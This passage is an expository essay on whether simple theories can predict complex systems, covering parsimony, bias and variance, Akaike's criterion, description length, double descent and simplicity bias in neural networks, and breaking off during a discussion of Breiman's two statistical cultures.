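# Can simple theories predict complex systems, and can compact models explain large neural networks?

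## What makes a theory simple, a system complex and a prediction good

Scientists have long preferred the simpler of two theories that account for the same facts. This preference is called Ockham's razor, after the medieval friar William of Ockham, or the principle of parsimony. Its best support comes from physics, where a few short equations describe the motion of planets and the behaviour of light. Researchers disagree about whether similarly simple theories can describe languages, economies and brains, and very large computer models have sharpened the dispute. The Santa Fe Institute's *A sharp look into Ockham's razor* (2025) notes that AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and ChatGPT, which writes text, have begun to outperform simpler models. People also want to understand these programs, which raises the question of whether a large neural network itself has a short description.

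A compact theory is one that a person can state, hold in mind and apply, such as Galileo's law of falling bodies. Under this law, an object dropped from rest falls a distance of $d = \frac{1}{2}gt^2$, where $t$ is the time since release and $g$ is a constant of about 9.8 metres per second squared. Once someone has measured $g$, predicting the distance takes only arithmetic. After two seconds, for example, a stone has fallen about 20 metres.

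A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, also makes predictions. Given the beginning of a text, it computes how likely each possible next word is. It does this with billions of parameters (adjustable numbers), too many for anyone to hold in mind. "Simple", "complex", "explain" and "predict" each have more than one meaning, so whether the law is simple and explains while the model is complex and only predicts depends on which meanings we use.

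### Two meanings of simplicity

*Is Ockham's razor losing its edge?*, a review by Dubova, Chandramouli and colleagues, separates two kinds of parsimony that scientists often treat as one. Parsimony by constraints means that a theory is inflexible, so it is compatible with few possible patterns of data. For example, the hypothesis that an untested drug has no effect allows one outcome, while the hypothesis that it has some effect, good or bad and of any size, allows nearly any outcome. Parsimony by components means that a theory has few causes, variables or mechanisms. Noam Chomsky's universal grammar, which derives the variety of human languages from a few fundamental rules, is simpler in this sense than a theory with separate rules for each language.

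A theory with more components is often more flexible. When a statistician adds a variable to a regression, the model gains a component and can fit more patterns, because the weight on that variable is free to vary. But extra components don't add flexibility if they leave nothing to adjust. Dubova and colleagues give the example of quantum electrodynamics, the theory of how light and electrically charged matter interact, which they describe as having many theoretical components yet making extremely precise predictions.

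An electron acts as a tiny magnet, and physicists can both calculate and measure its strength very precisely. In natural units the calculation starts from 1 and adds corrections in rising powers of the fine-structure constant, a measured number of about 1/137 that sets the strength of the electromagnetic force. The first correction brings the value to about 1.00116. Gabrielse and Venanzoni (2025), in *Measured Lepton Magnetic Moments*, recount that the fifth required theorists to evaluate 12,672 diagrams, each standing for an integral. *Measurement of the Electron Magnetic Moment* (2022) reports a measured value obtained blind, without reference to any prediction or earlier measurement. Prediction and measurement agree to about 0.7 parts in a trillion. Physicists cannot currently claim closer agreement because the prediction needs the fine-structure constant as an input, and the two best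 measurements of that constant disagree by more than five standard deviations.

The theory is simple in the sense that nobody can tune it to fit a different electron. How many components it has is less clear, and Dubova and colleagues concede that it is often unclear what should count as a component. The 12,672 diagrams are terms in a calculation rather than parts of the theory, and the theory's few measured inputs are the fine-structure constant and some ratios of particle masses.

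The opposite case is a formula with a single parameter that can reproduce any set of data whatever. Boué (2019), in *Real numbers, data science and chaos*, writes it as

$$f_\alpha(x) = \sin^2\left(2^{x\tau}\arcsin\sqrt{\alpha}\right)$$

where $x$ counts off the data points, $\tau$ is the number of binary digits of accuracy per point, and $\alpha$ is the one adjustable number. (It has nothing to do with the fine-structure constant.) The trick is almost embarrassing once one sees it. Write each data value as a binary number of, say, eight digits. String all of them together and read the string as one very long number between 0 and 1. Multiplying that number by $2^8$ and dropping the whole part moves the string eight places to the left, which brings the next data value to the front. The sine and its inverse only dress this shifting up as a smooth formula. By choosing $\alpha$, Boué draws animals,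 produces a recording of a voice speaking the words "Hello world" and generates small colour pictures.

An old challenge, associated with the mathematician John von Neumann, is to draw an elephant with four parameters. *Fitting an Elephant with Four non-Zero Parameters* (2024) attempts this with four cosine terms, and notes that the task is trivial without agreed constraints, since one could encode a pattern in a number. Boué's formula does this. For 1,000 data points at eight binary digits each, $\alpha$ needs about 2,400 decimal digits, so the parameter stores the data without compressing them. The formula has as few parameters as Galileo's law, but it rules out almost nothing, so it is hardly a theory. Boué concludes that counting parameters is a poor way to measure complexity, and that measures based on description length, the number of digits needed to write everything down, are better.

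### Complicated and complex systems

A car engine is complicated rather than complex, because a mechanic can study each of its hundreds of parts alone and work out what the whole will do. The Santa Fe Institute's glossary defines a *complex system* as a large number of interacting components, without central control, whose joint behaviour goes beyond what the sum of their individual behaviours would explain or predict. The University of Bristol's *Using reason to define a complex system* gives the example of a flock of birds that splits around a skyscraper and closes up again on the far side. The birds have no plan for the flock, which results from their interactions as each follows a few simple rules about its own movement.

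The flock is an awkward example for anyone who thinks that complex systems need large theories. Its behaviour cannot be read off a single bird, and yet the rules are short. So "complex system" and "system without a compact theory" are different ideas, and it takes evidence to get from one to the other. (It also takes evidence to get from flocks to economies, where the parts differ from one another and change their rules.)

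Writers disagree about how sharply complicated systems differ from complex ones. Poli argues in *A Note on the Difference Between Complicated and Complex Social Systems* that the difference is one of type and depends on whether decomposing a system into smaller parts is the right way to understand it. Van der Merwe argues in *Collapsing the Complicated/Complex Distinction* that the boundary is vague and that supposedly complicated systems turn out to be complex on close inspection. The blog post *life is complexicated* (2015) adds that real-world systems are usually both, because they have many specialised parts, like a factory, and also organise themselves in ways that no part dictates. According to the Santa Fe Institute's *complexity* entry, the word has no rigorous definition outside a specific context.

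Van der Merwe's view seems the safer one to work with, and adopting it gives up little. The useful question about any system is how much one can learn by studying its parts separately, and the answer can be a matter of degree. For a trained neural network, the answer is not obvious in advance, because engineers know every connection in it, as they do in a car, but nobody chose what each part would do.

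### What a prediction is about

A claim that a theory predicts a system is incomplete until it names the quantity being predicted. Dubova and colleagues contrast a forecast that it will rain in Moscow at three tomorrow afternoon with a forecast that the city's average precipitation will follow a monthly curve that peaks in February. These call for different models, and success at one is weak evidence of success at the other. Similarly, an insurer may know quite accurately how many houses will burn down next year but have no idea which ones. For language models, predicting the average error over a large body of text is likewise different from predicting the answer to one particular question.

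Where the new cases lie also matters. Boué fitted his formula to 95 daily values of the S&P 500, an index of American share prices, and it reproduced all of them from a parameter of about 230 digits. From day 96 on, the output was random because the stored digits had run out. The formula would do no better between the stored points, because half a step shifts the string by four digits instead of eight, so the output would begin with the last digits of the previous value. Reproducing data already used to fit a model is therefore no test of its predictions. Forecasters test a model on cases they have held back. These may fall within the range of the old cases or beyond it, and the two tests differ in difficulty.

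Galileo's law also fails outside its range. A skydiver eventually stops accelerating because of air resistance, and $g$ is noticeably smaller at a height of several thousand kilometres. But physicists know what the law leaves out, so they can tell where it is likely to fail, which they couldn't tell from Boué's formula. Machine learning researchers use the term distribution shift for a difference between the cases a model was fitted to and the cases it must now predict.

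### Prediction and explanation

In *To Explain or to Predict?*, Shmueli (2010) defines explanatory modelling as the use of statistical models to test claims about causes, and predictive modelling as the use of any model or algorithm to predict new observations. The inputs to a predictive model need not cause the output, as long as they carry information about it.

Her example is the Netflix Prize. In 2006 the film-rental company Netflix offered one million dollars for a program that would predict customers' ratings at least 10 percent more accurately than its own. The winners, in 2009, were three teams that had joined together and combined a great many methods. One of those teams had already found that knowing which films a customer had chosen to rate helped predict ratings, whatever scores the customer gave, and that data on actors and directors could not improve its best models. Actors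 and directors surely affect whether people enjoy a film, so the team had learned something about predicting ratings but only a little about taste.

Shmueli treats explanatory and predictive power as two dimensions, so a model can score high or low on each. Ptolemy's astronomy wrongly puts the Earth at the centre, yet navigators relied on it until recently. Darwin's theory of evolution explains a great deal, but Shmueli lists it among theories that nobody can test for predictive accuracy, though biologists might disagree. She also proves that, for a simple regression, a model that wrongly leaves out a real cause can predict better than the correct model. This happens when the data are noisy or few, or when the omitted cause has a small effect, because estimating its influence then adds more error than including it removes. Predictive success therefore doesn't prove that a model is true, whether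 the model is small or large.

Shmueli reports that Descartes wrote a scathing review of Galileo's *Two New Sciences*, which contains the law of falling bodies, mainly because Galileo had not identified the causes of what he described. By Descartes's standard, this famous, compact law predicted how bodies fall without explaining why. People now make much the same complaint about neural networks.

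### What a neural network is, and what it would mean to understand one

A neural network is a long calculation that repeats one small step. A unit, or artificial neuron, multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and applies a simple fixed function to the sum, such as one that replaces negative sums with zero. The units form layers, and the outputs of one layer, called its activations, are the inputs to the next. Most of a network's parameters are weights.

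Training sets a neural network's weights automatically, starting from random values. The computer runs the network on a batch of examples and calculates the loss, a number that measures how wrong the outputs were. It then calculates, for every weight, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and moves the weight a little in the direction that lowers it. It repeats these steps a very large number of times, each time with the next batch of examples.

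A large language model is a network trained in this way on an enormous body of text. The text is split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the network outputs a probability for each possible next token. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token, averaged over the text. A probability of one half gives a loss of about 0.69, and a probability of one hundredth gives about 4.6. To produce text, the program picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the network again. Companies usually go on to train the model on sample answers and on scored attempts at tasks, so a finished chatbot is no longer purely a predictor of text.

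Anyone who has a network's weights can look up each one and repeat any of the network's calculations exactly. But a list of weights is more like the digits of Boué's $\alpha$ than like $g$, which one can measure with a pendulum and which means the same thing in every use of the law. The effect of a single weight depends on the weights around it and on the current input, so reading through the weights would not help much in understanding the network. Reading a billion of them at one per second would also take more than thirty years.

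A system's size only partly determines how hard it is to understand. Dubova and colleagues note that networks of just two neurons behave in such varied ways that researchers have studied them intensively, while a model of working memory with thousands of neurons can be understood in terms of brain areas rather than individual cells. A description at the right level helps, and a complete list of the smallest parts does not provide one. Feeling that one understands a model is not enough either. They cite an experiment in which academic economists drew faulty conclusions from a regression with one variable and did not notice. A stricter test is whether a person can predict, without running the network, what it will do with a new input or after one of its parts is changed.

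Dubova and colleagues also distinguish understanding a model from using it to understand the world. For example, someone can understand exactly how Boué's formula works and learn nothing about share prices. Similarly, an account of how a language model completes a sentence might or might not teach linguists anything about language.

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to find the mechanisms inside a trained network that produce its outputs. Researchers look for features and circuits. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, often as a direction in its activations. A circuit is a connected set of features or components that together carry out one computation. A common check is ablation, in which researchers remove a part of the network and measure what the network can no longer do. Others build a simplified model, which is smaller and readable and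 should reproduce the network's behaviour.

### Four views and four questions

Researchers who accept all of these distinctions can still disagree about what kind of theory to build. Some think simpler theories predict better because flexible theories overfit, meaning they fit the noise in past data along with the pattern. Others think a theory of a complex system has to be large because the system's behaviour depends on more detail than a short formula can contain. A third view, which comes from physics, is that simple laws appear even in complex systems once one averages over the detail, which physicists call coarse-graining. Others would first look for stable relations between measured quantities and study the mechanisms behind them later.

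The views differ on four questions. Do complex models predict better than simple ones when both are tested on the same new cases? Do simple laws describe neural networks as a whole, such as a law relating a network's size to its loss? Does training produce compact mechanisms inside a network that a person could find and write down? And does a simplified account of a network still predict its behaviour in situations unlike those researchers used to derive it?

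## The case that simpler theories predict better

The best argument for simple theories is that they are less likely to overfit. Any set of measurements is finite and contains noise, meaning variation that will not repeat in the next set. A flexible theory will fit some of that noise, which makes its predictions of the next set worse. An inflexible theory is less able to fit noise, so it can predict better even when it is false. This argument does not require nature to be simple, which would be hard to establish.

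### Bias, variance and noise

Suppose a chemist measures 20 points that lie roughly along a straight line. A line has two parameters and will miss most of the points by a little. A polynomial of degree 19 has 20 parameters and can pass through every point exactly, but only by swinging up and down between them, so a twenty-first measurement will probably land far from the curve. Adding a parameter never worsens the fit to the old points, so the chemist can't tell from the fit alone when her predictions have started to get worse.

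Statisticians make the argument exact by splitting the expected error into three parts. Let the measured quantity be $y = f(x) + \varepsilon$, where $f$ is the true pattern and $\varepsilon$ is noise with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. A researcher fits a model to one set of training data and gets the curve $\hat f$. Another set would have given a slightly different curve, and $\bar f$ is the average of the curves over all the training sets she might have drawn. Her error on a new measurement is then

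$$y - \hat f = \varepsilon + (f - \bar f) + (\bar f - \hat f)$$

Now square this and average over the noise and the training sets. The cross terms vanish, because the new noise has nothing to do with the training data and because $\hat f$ lies above its own average as much as below it. Three squares remain:

$$E\left[(y-\hat f)^2\right] = \sigma^2 + (f-\bar f)^2 + E\left[(\hat f-\bar f)^2\right]$$

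The first term is the noise, which no model can predict. The second is the squared bias, the error that would remain if the researcher could average the fitted curves from endless training sets. The third is the variance, which measures how much the fitted curve changes from one training set to another.

For ordinary linear regression with $k$ parameters and $n$ data points, the variance at the training inputs averages $\sigma^2 k/n$. With 20 points, a straight line has a variance of $0.1\sigma^2$ and a degree-nine polynomial, which has ten parameters, has a variance of $0.5\sigma^2$. The line therefore predicts better unless its squared bias exceeds the polynomial's by more than $0.4\sigma^2$. With 2,000 points, that threshold drops to $0.004\sigma^2$, so even a slight curve in the true pattern would favour the polynomial. This argument for simplicity is therefore strongest when data are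 few or noisy.

### Akaike's criterion

In practice nobody can calculate the bias, because nobody knows $f$, but in regression a researcher can still estimate the error on new data by adding a correction to the error on the training data. The $k$ fitted parameters fit some of the noise in the training data, which lowers the average squared error on those data by $\sigma^2k/n$. Fitting that noise also raises the average squared error on fresh measurements at the same inputs by the same amount. The correction is therefore $2\sigma^2k/n$, whatever $f$ is.

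In 1973 the statistician Hirotugu Akaike derived a general version of this correction for models that assign probabilities to data. His criterion is

$$\text{AIC} = 2k - 2\ln L$$

where $L$ is the highest probability that the model can give to the observed data once its parameters are adjusted to them. A lower score means better expected predictions. For example, a model with 4 parameters and $\ln L = -50$ scores 108, while a model with 7 parameters and $\ln L = -48$ scores 110. The second model fits better, and yet we should expect the first to predict better. Each extra parameter has to raise $\ln L$ by more than 1 to pay for itself, and here three parameters raised it by only 2. Three useless parameters would raise it by about 1.5 on average, just by fitting noise, and by 2 or more about a quarter of the time. (A gap of two points is a weak preference, though, and another sample could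 easily reverse it.)

Philosophers had long argued over which curve to draw through a set of points, since infinitely many curves pass near them. The traditional view was that the data can't settle the curve's form, so simplicity, prior probabilities or a background theory must. In *How to Tell When Simpler, More Unified, or Less Ad Hoc Theories...*, Forster and Sober (1994) replied that the data can help, because Akaike's result shows how to use them to estimate how accurately each family of curves will predict. Simplicity then matters as a means to accuracy, and there is no need to value it for its own sake. The same reasoning supports unified theories, which account for several phenomena with one set of adjustable numbers, and counts against ad hoc theories, whose defenders add an adjustable number whenever a prediction fails. Dubova and colleagues similarly suggest that the main goal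 of criteria like Akaike's is arguably to assess predictive accuracy, with parsimony as a by-product.

Akaike's derivation assumes that the new data come from the same source as the old, that there are many more data points than parameters, and that the probability of the data varies smoothly with each parameter around its best value. The one-parameter formula that Boué used to draw animals badly violates the last assumption, because changing a late digit of its parameter changes one data point completely. With $k = 1$ and a perfect fit, the formula would get an excellent score even though its predictions are random. A dishonest researcher could get an even better score by fitting a wiggly curve and then presenting it as a theory with no adjustable parameters. Counting parameters is informative only if the researcher chose the family of curves before looking at the data.

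### Description length and the Bayesian penalty

Minimum description length, which Jorma Rissanen proposed in 1978 and Peter Grünwald has developed since, replaces the count of parameters with a count of digits. Imagine sending the data to someone in two parts. The first part describes a hypothesis $H$, and the second describes the data $D$ with the help of that hypothesis. The best hypothesis is the one that minimises the total length

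$$L(H) + L(D \mid H)$$

A record of 1,000 tosses of a bent coin, 100 of them heads, takes 1,000 bits (binary digits) to send as it stands. If the receiver knows that heads come up a tenth of the time, an efficient code needs only about 469 bits, because it can give short codewords to long runs of tails. Stating the frequency takes about 5 more bits, since 1,000 tosses don't determine it accurately enough to justify further digits, so the total is about 474. A rival theory might give heads one frequency after a head and another after a tail. That theory needs a second number, so it is worth adopting only if it shortens the encoded tosses by more than about 5 bits. Measured the same way, by total length, Boué's formula saves nothing.

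The Bayesian version of the argument concerns how a theory distributes its probability. David MacKay, a physicist, did much to popularise it. The probabilities that a theory gives to all possible sets of data must add up to one, so a theory that allows for many outcomes can't give much probability to any of them. To compare two theories, a Bayesian asks how probable each made the data before anyone adjusted its parameters, which means averaging over all the values that the parameters might have had:

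$$P(D \mid M) = \int P(D \mid \theta, M)\, P(\theta \mid M)\, d\theta$$

Here $M$ is the theory, $\theta$ its parameters and $P(\theta \mid M)$ the prior, the probability of each parameter value before the data come in. Suppose that ten tosses of a coin give six heads. The theory that the coin is fair gives this exact sequence a probability of 1/1024, or about 0.00098. A theory that allows any bias fits better at its best setting, 0.6, which gives the sequence a probability of 0.0012. But averaged over all settings, the probability is only 0.00043, so the sequence is about 2.3 times as probable under the fair-coin theory. If there had been nine heads, the sequence would be about 9 times as probable under the flexible theory. Averaging produces the penalty on flexibility, which MacKay called the Occam factor, without anyone having to add it by hand.

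Both methods require choosing a prior. In a two-part code, the choice is which hypotheses get short descriptions, because spending $b$ bits on a hypothesis corresponds to giving it a prior probability of $2^{-b}$. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) shows that the prior can change which polynomial Bayesian comparison favours. A standard textbook by Christopher Bishop reports that the comparison picks a polynomial of intermediate degree. Wilson traces this result to a prior that treats all the coefficients alike, under which a high-degree polynomial nearly always fluctuates wildly. If the prior instead expects the coefficients of higher powers to be small, Bayesian comparison can favour a polynomial of arbitrarily high degree. The Occam factor therefore penalises theories that spread their probability widely, which a theory with many parameters doesn't necessarily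 do.

### Simple in which language, and on which data?

The philosopher Nelson Goodman gave a famous reason to doubt that any one code is the right one for measuring simplicity. He defined "grue" to apply to things that are green if someone examines them before a certain future date, and blue otherwise. Every emerald examined so far fits "all emeralds are grue" as well as it fits "all emeralds are green". The second hypothesis seems simpler to us because it mentions no date. But for a speaker whose basic words were "grue" and "bleen", which swaps the two colors, "green" would be the word whose definition needs a date. Coordinates give a less contrived example. A circle of radius 1 around the origin is $x^2 + y^2 = 1$ in ordinary coordinates and just $r = 1$ in polar coordinates, but most straight lines have longer formulas in polar coordinates.

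Computer scientists have a partial answer to how simplicity should be measured. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. Changing the programming language changes this length by at most a fixed amount, because a program in one language can run in another once someone adds a translator. The translator's length hardly matters for a very long record, but for a short one it can exceed the length of the rest of the program. Nobody can compute Kolmogorov complexity exactly, and people also disagree about what to count. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity in the Philosophy of Science* lists few causes, few adjustable parameters, few extraneous assumptions and a unified explanation of the data as marks of a simple theory.

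Even an agreed measure would not show that simple theories predict better in general. David Wolpert's "no free lunch" theorem, proved in 1996, says that every learning method does equally well on unseen cases when averaged over all possible patterns in the world. For example, suppose a question has seven yes-or-no inputs, which gives 128 possible combinations, and the answer to each is also yes or no. A learner sees the answers for 64 combinations. About $2 \times 10^{19}$ rules agree with those answers, and for any unseen combination exactly half of them give "yes". If all the rules are equally likely, preferring either simple or complex ones predicts no better than a coin toss.

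Akaike's criterion can work despite Wolpert's theorem because the two concern different inputs. In my example of fresh measurements at the same inputs, the learner had already seen something relevant, so no assumption about $f$ was necessary. Wolpert's theorem concerns inputs that the learner has never seen. Predicting those requires assuming that the pattern continues in some way, and preferring a simple continuation is an assumption about the world. It has probably been a good one, because almost all of the possible rules in the small case look like random noise, while most of the data that scientists study don't. But that is an empirical finding, and it could hold for planets and fail for economies.

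### When a simplifying assumption is false

Betting on simplicity fails when a simplifying assumption is wrong, because the wrong assumption adds bias that more data will not remove. Dubova and colleagues similarly conclude that parsimony helps prediction when reliable knowledge supports the simplification, for example that most variables have no effect on the outcome, and hurts when the simplification is mistaken. In their example, if most untested drugs do nothing, assuming that a new one does nothing will usually give good predictions. But aspirin has known effects on the body, so a model that allows it several side effects might predict better than one that allows none.

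They add that a wrongly simplified model can show patterns that don't exist, as well as miss real ones. For instance, simple models of brain activity can show oscillations when the activity is only changing slowly across space and time. They also criticise models in psychology and the social sciences that leave out the population, time and place, since these details often affect the outcome. But they see little evidence that complex models beat simple ones built on a few important variables at predicting reoffending or how children in fragile families will fare.

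This verdict seems right, but it gives limited guidance. A researcher often can't tell whether an assumption is reliable until she has tested its predictions, and by then she no longer needs parsimony to choose a model. Parsimony is most useful early on, when data are scarce and a flexible model would have high variance.

### Double descent

Many models with more parameters than data points predict well, although everything so far suggests they should predict terribly. Dubova and colleagues reproduce an example in which polynomials of degree 1, 3, 20 and 1,000 are fitted to noisy data from a cubic curve. The straight line can't follow the curve and the polynomial of degree 20 swings wildly, as the theory of overfitting predicts. But the polynomial of degree 1,000 predicts about as well as the cubic. As the number of parameters grows, the error falls, then rises, then falls again. Researchers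 call this pattern double descent, a name that comes from a 2019 paper by Mikhail Belkin and others, though Wilson traces the effect back to at least 1989.

Linear regression shows how this happens. With 100 observations of independent, normally distributed input variables, the variance of predictions at new inputs is about $0.1\sigma^2$ with 10 parameters, $1\sigma^2$ with 50 and $10\sigma^2$ with 90. It grows without limit as the number of parameters approaches 100, because only one set of weights then fits the data exactly, and those weights must be very large to fit the noise too. Beyond 100 parameters, infinitely many sets of weights fit exactly, and the usual method selects the set with the smallest sum of squares. (If the only data were $w_1 + w_2 = 2$, it would select 1 and 1 over 100 and −98.) Adding parameters allows these weights to be smaller, and the variance drops to about $11\sigma^2$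 with 110 parameters, $1\sigma^2$ with 200 and $0.1\sigma^2$ with 1,000.

The low variance comes with a large bias. With 1,000 unrelated variables and 100 observations, the smallest weights that fit the data capture on average only a tenth of each true effect. Total error is low only when small weights suit the pattern in the data. *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) attributes the second descent to well-chosen inductive biases. An inductive bias is a tendency to select some solutions over others that fit equally well, and it differs from the bias in the error formula. The paper also cites later work by Belkin and others in which the error curve can have any number of peaks, depending on how the data and the learning method interact. A modeller therefore can't count on a second descent just by adding parameters.

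### The reply that training favours simple functions

Defenders of parsimony can reply that the huge model has not escaped their argument. It has many parameters, but the solution that training finds is simple, so the constraint has moved from the model's form into the way it is fitted. Wilson develops this reply in detail. His main example is a polynomial of high degree with a penalty on its coefficients that grows with the power of $x$:

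$$\text{loss} = \text{misfit to the data} + \sum_j \gamma^j w_j^2, \qquad \gamma > 1$$

where $w_j$ is the coefficient of $x^j$. If the data lie on a line, the cheapest solution is a line. If they don't, the fit can still use the higher powers, at a cost. Wilson compared polynomials of degree 2, degree 15, and degree 15 with this penalty on three problems of different complexity, for various amounts of data. The penalised polynomial did as well as the others or better in every case. He calls such a preference a soft inductive bias, because it discourages complicated solutions without ruling them out. A polynomial of degree 150 with a similar penalty described structured data reasonably well, and could also fit pure noise exactly. Neural networks had surprised many researchers by showing the same combination.

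Neural networks usually have no such explicit penalty, so the preference must come from elsewhere. Dubova and colleagues suggest that it may come from the algorithms that fit the model. Wilson thinks these algorithms matter less than people assume, and he cites an experiment in which researchers drew weights at random until they found a network with low loss. Networks found this way generalised about as well as trained ones. His explanation is that good solutions occupy far more of the space of possible weights than overfitted ones do, and that enlarging the network increases the good solutions' share. He concedes that researchers still don't know why larger networks seem to have a stronger preference for compressible solutions.

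The most direct test of the reply that I know of is *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025). The researchers used the small case described above, with seven yes-or-no inputs and 128 combinations. Each rule is then a string of 128 zeros and ones, and there are about $3 \times 10^{38}$ possible rules. They drew random weights for a ten-layer network 100 million times and recorded which rule each network computed. They measured a rule's complexity by how well its string compresses under a Lempel-Ziv method, which looks for repeated patterns, as zip programs do.

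An individual simple rule came up far more often than an individual complex one. The probability of a rule fell roughly as $2^{-K}$, where $K$ is its complexity. Since the number of rules with complexity $K$ grows as $2^K$, the two effects cancel, and an untrained network is about equally likely to compute a rule at each level of complexity. If all rules were equally likely, untrained networks would almost always compute complex ones, because there are far more of them.

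Earlier studies had found similar preferences for simple rules but could not change them, so some other property of networks might have been responsible for their good predictions. Mingard and colleagues weakened the preference by drawing the initial weights from a wider range in a network with a particular activation function. They trained both kinds of network on 64 of the combinations until they made no mistakes, then tested them on the other 64. The networks with the weaker preference did much worse when the true rule was simple, and both kinds did badly when it was very complex. A learner that chose at random among the rules that fit the training data did no better than chance, whether the true rule was simple or complex.

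Surprisingly, the weakened networks still strongly preferred simplicity. Their simplest rules were about $10^{25}$ times more probable than the average rule, but this was too little to offset the number of complex rules. Having some preference for simplicity is therefore not enough, at least here. In another test, the researchers discarded every solution above a chosen level of complexity. Raising this limit beyond the complexity of the true rule steadily increased the random learner's error, but made little difference to the network with the stronger preference. This supports the reply quite well, because the limit mainly helped the learner that had no preference of its own.

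It is less certain how far the result extends to large networks. An earlier version of the paper, *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (2023), reported similar patterns for networks that classify handwritten digits and small photographs. The group could not calculate all the probabilities for these larger problems and had to use a different measure of complexity, which estimates how densely packed the boundaries between the network's categories are. The paper also says that much of the recent progress in systems such as GPT-4 probably comes from inductive biases well beyond simplicity.

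A preference for simple functions can also make predictions worse. If nearly all the cows in a collection of photographs stand on grass, "green background" is a simpler rule than anything about the shape of a cow, and it will pass a test on held-back photographs from the same collection. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that a simple solution to a problem that has long defeated engineers probably relies on a shortcut like this, and will fail when conditions change. The researchers therefore counted simplicity against a solution, the reverse of Ockham's razor. They trained a deliberately small network and treated what it could learn easily as a sign that the data contained a shortcut.

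### Why there is no agreed measure of this simplicity

"Training favours simple functions" would be an empty claim if "simple" just meant "whatever makes networks predict well". Researchers therefore need a measure that they can apply without looking at the test results, and they have several. Compressed file size is one. The sum of squared weights is another. Wilson also uses effective dimensionality, which counts how many combinations of parameters the data pin down:

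$$N_{\text{eff}} = \sum_i \frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i + \alpha}$$

Each $\lambda_i$ measures how sharply the loss rises when the weights move in one direction, and $\alpha$ sets the threshold for counting a direction. If four directions have values of 100, 10, 0.01 and 0.01 and $\alpha$ is 1, the effective dimensionality is about 1.9, although the model has four parameters. In Wilson's experiments, the effective dimensionality rose until the model could fit the training data perfectly, then fell along with the test error.

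These measures can disagree, and each depends on a convention. Wilson acknowledges that one can change a network's weights to make the loss look sharper or flatter without changing the function the network computes. The Lempel-Ziv measure depends on the order of the 128 inputs, although Mingard and colleagues note that other measures gave similar results. Dubova and colleagues point out more basic disagreements about whether parsimony is a property of a model alone or of a model relative to its data, and whether one should assess it before or after fitting. The survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) calls it "a challenging puzzle" to say which measure of complexity the training process keeps low in different settings.

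Kolmogorov complexity would be the natural common standard, but since nobody can compute it, researchers substitute whatever compression they can carry out. This at least gives an upper limit, and Wilson shows that an upper limit is enough for a guarantee. Give every possible function $h$ a prior probability $P(h)$ before seeing the data. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every function satisfies

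$$\text{true error rate} \le \text{training error rate} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(h)} + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}}{2n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of independent training examples. Suppose there are 50,000 examples and $\delta$ is 0.05. If the prior gives a function probability $2^{-1000}$, roughly what a description of 1,000 bits earns, its true error rate is at most about 8 percentage points above its training error. At 100,000 bits the margin is 83 points, and the guarantee is worthless. Wilson reports that a bound of this general kind limits the error of one network with millions of parameters to 16.6 percent on a standard set of small photographs, so the network must be far more compressible than its parameter count suggests.

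However, the formula holds for any prior fixed in advance. A prior that favoured complicated functions would give them the same guarantee. Overfitting is limited because only a few functions can have a high prior probability, so a good fit by one of them is unlikely to be luck. Favouring short descriptions is one way to choose those few, and it works to the extent that real data have short descriptions in the language we use. Wilson believes that they do, and that large networks also tend towards short descriptions. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) are less satisfied with the older theory, and write in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that networks generalise better than classical approaches can guarantee or explain.

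If Wilson and Mingard's group are right, double descent is compatible with parsimony by constraints but counts strongly against judging a model by its number of parameters. Their result still doesn't provide a compact theory. A network that compresses to 100 kilobytes has a very short description compared with its original size, but that description is 800,000 bits long, too long for a person to hold in mind or apply.

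## The case that theories of complex systems must be large

An 800,000-bit description might have a much shorter equivalent, or it might be about as short as the subject allows. Sean Linehan takes the second view of complex systems in a March 2026 essay, excerpted in Conffab's *Billion-Parameter Theories* (2026). He suggests that the shortest adequate theory of an economy or a climate may have billions of parameters. The great theories of physics, he notes, turned out to be short, such as $F = ma$ for motion and $PV = nRT$ for gases, which suited people who had to reason with pencil and paper. Linehan thinks scientists were wrong to then assume that the same methods would work on everything.

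Researchers have found general patterns in complex systems, such as the power law, under which doubling the size of an event like an earthquake divides its frequency by a fixed number. Linehan objects that such a pattern gives only the shape of what will happen, so nobody can use it to intervene precisely. A large language model, by contrast, makes specific predictions and lets people ask what would follow if something were different. It is also far smaller than all human language use. He therefore counts it as a theory of language, and of the thought and culture behind language. He thinks the set of trained weights will always be large and specific to one system. Only the architecture, the arrangement of layers and operations that is fixed before training sets the weights, might be compact and universal.

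Linehan makes one claim about how large a theory must be and another about what deserves to be called a theory. The claim about size is decades older than large language models, and the people who developed it had mostly seen small models fail.

### Breiman's two cultures

In *Statistical Modeling*, Breiman (2001) divided statisticians into two cultures. Members of the first assume that a particular kind of formula, plus noise, produced their data. They fit the formula's parameters and interpret them. Breiman put 98 percent of statisticians in this group. Members of the second treat the process behind the data as unknown and look for any algorithm that predicts held-out cases well.

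He had joined the second culture during thirteen years as a consultant. In the 1970s he worked on an attempt to forecast ozone levels in Los Angeles twelve hours ahead from more than 450 weather variables. The team used large linear regressions, which gave too many false alarms. In another project he had to use a chemical's mass spectrum, a record of the weights of its molecules' fragments, to tell whether the chemical contained chlorine. The standard formulas were hard to apply because the spectra varied in length, so he designed 1,500 yes-or-no questions about a spectrum. An algorithm arranged them into a decision tree, in which each answer determines the next question. The tree was right 95 percent of the time.

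Breiman objected that the first culture's conclusions are about the model, and apply to nature only if the model resembles nature. A good fit to the data doesn't establish that resemblance. With 30 variables there are about 140,000 ways to choose five for a regression, and usually many of the resulting equations fit within one percent of the best but differ in which variables appear to matter. Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses tell conflicting stories about the same event.

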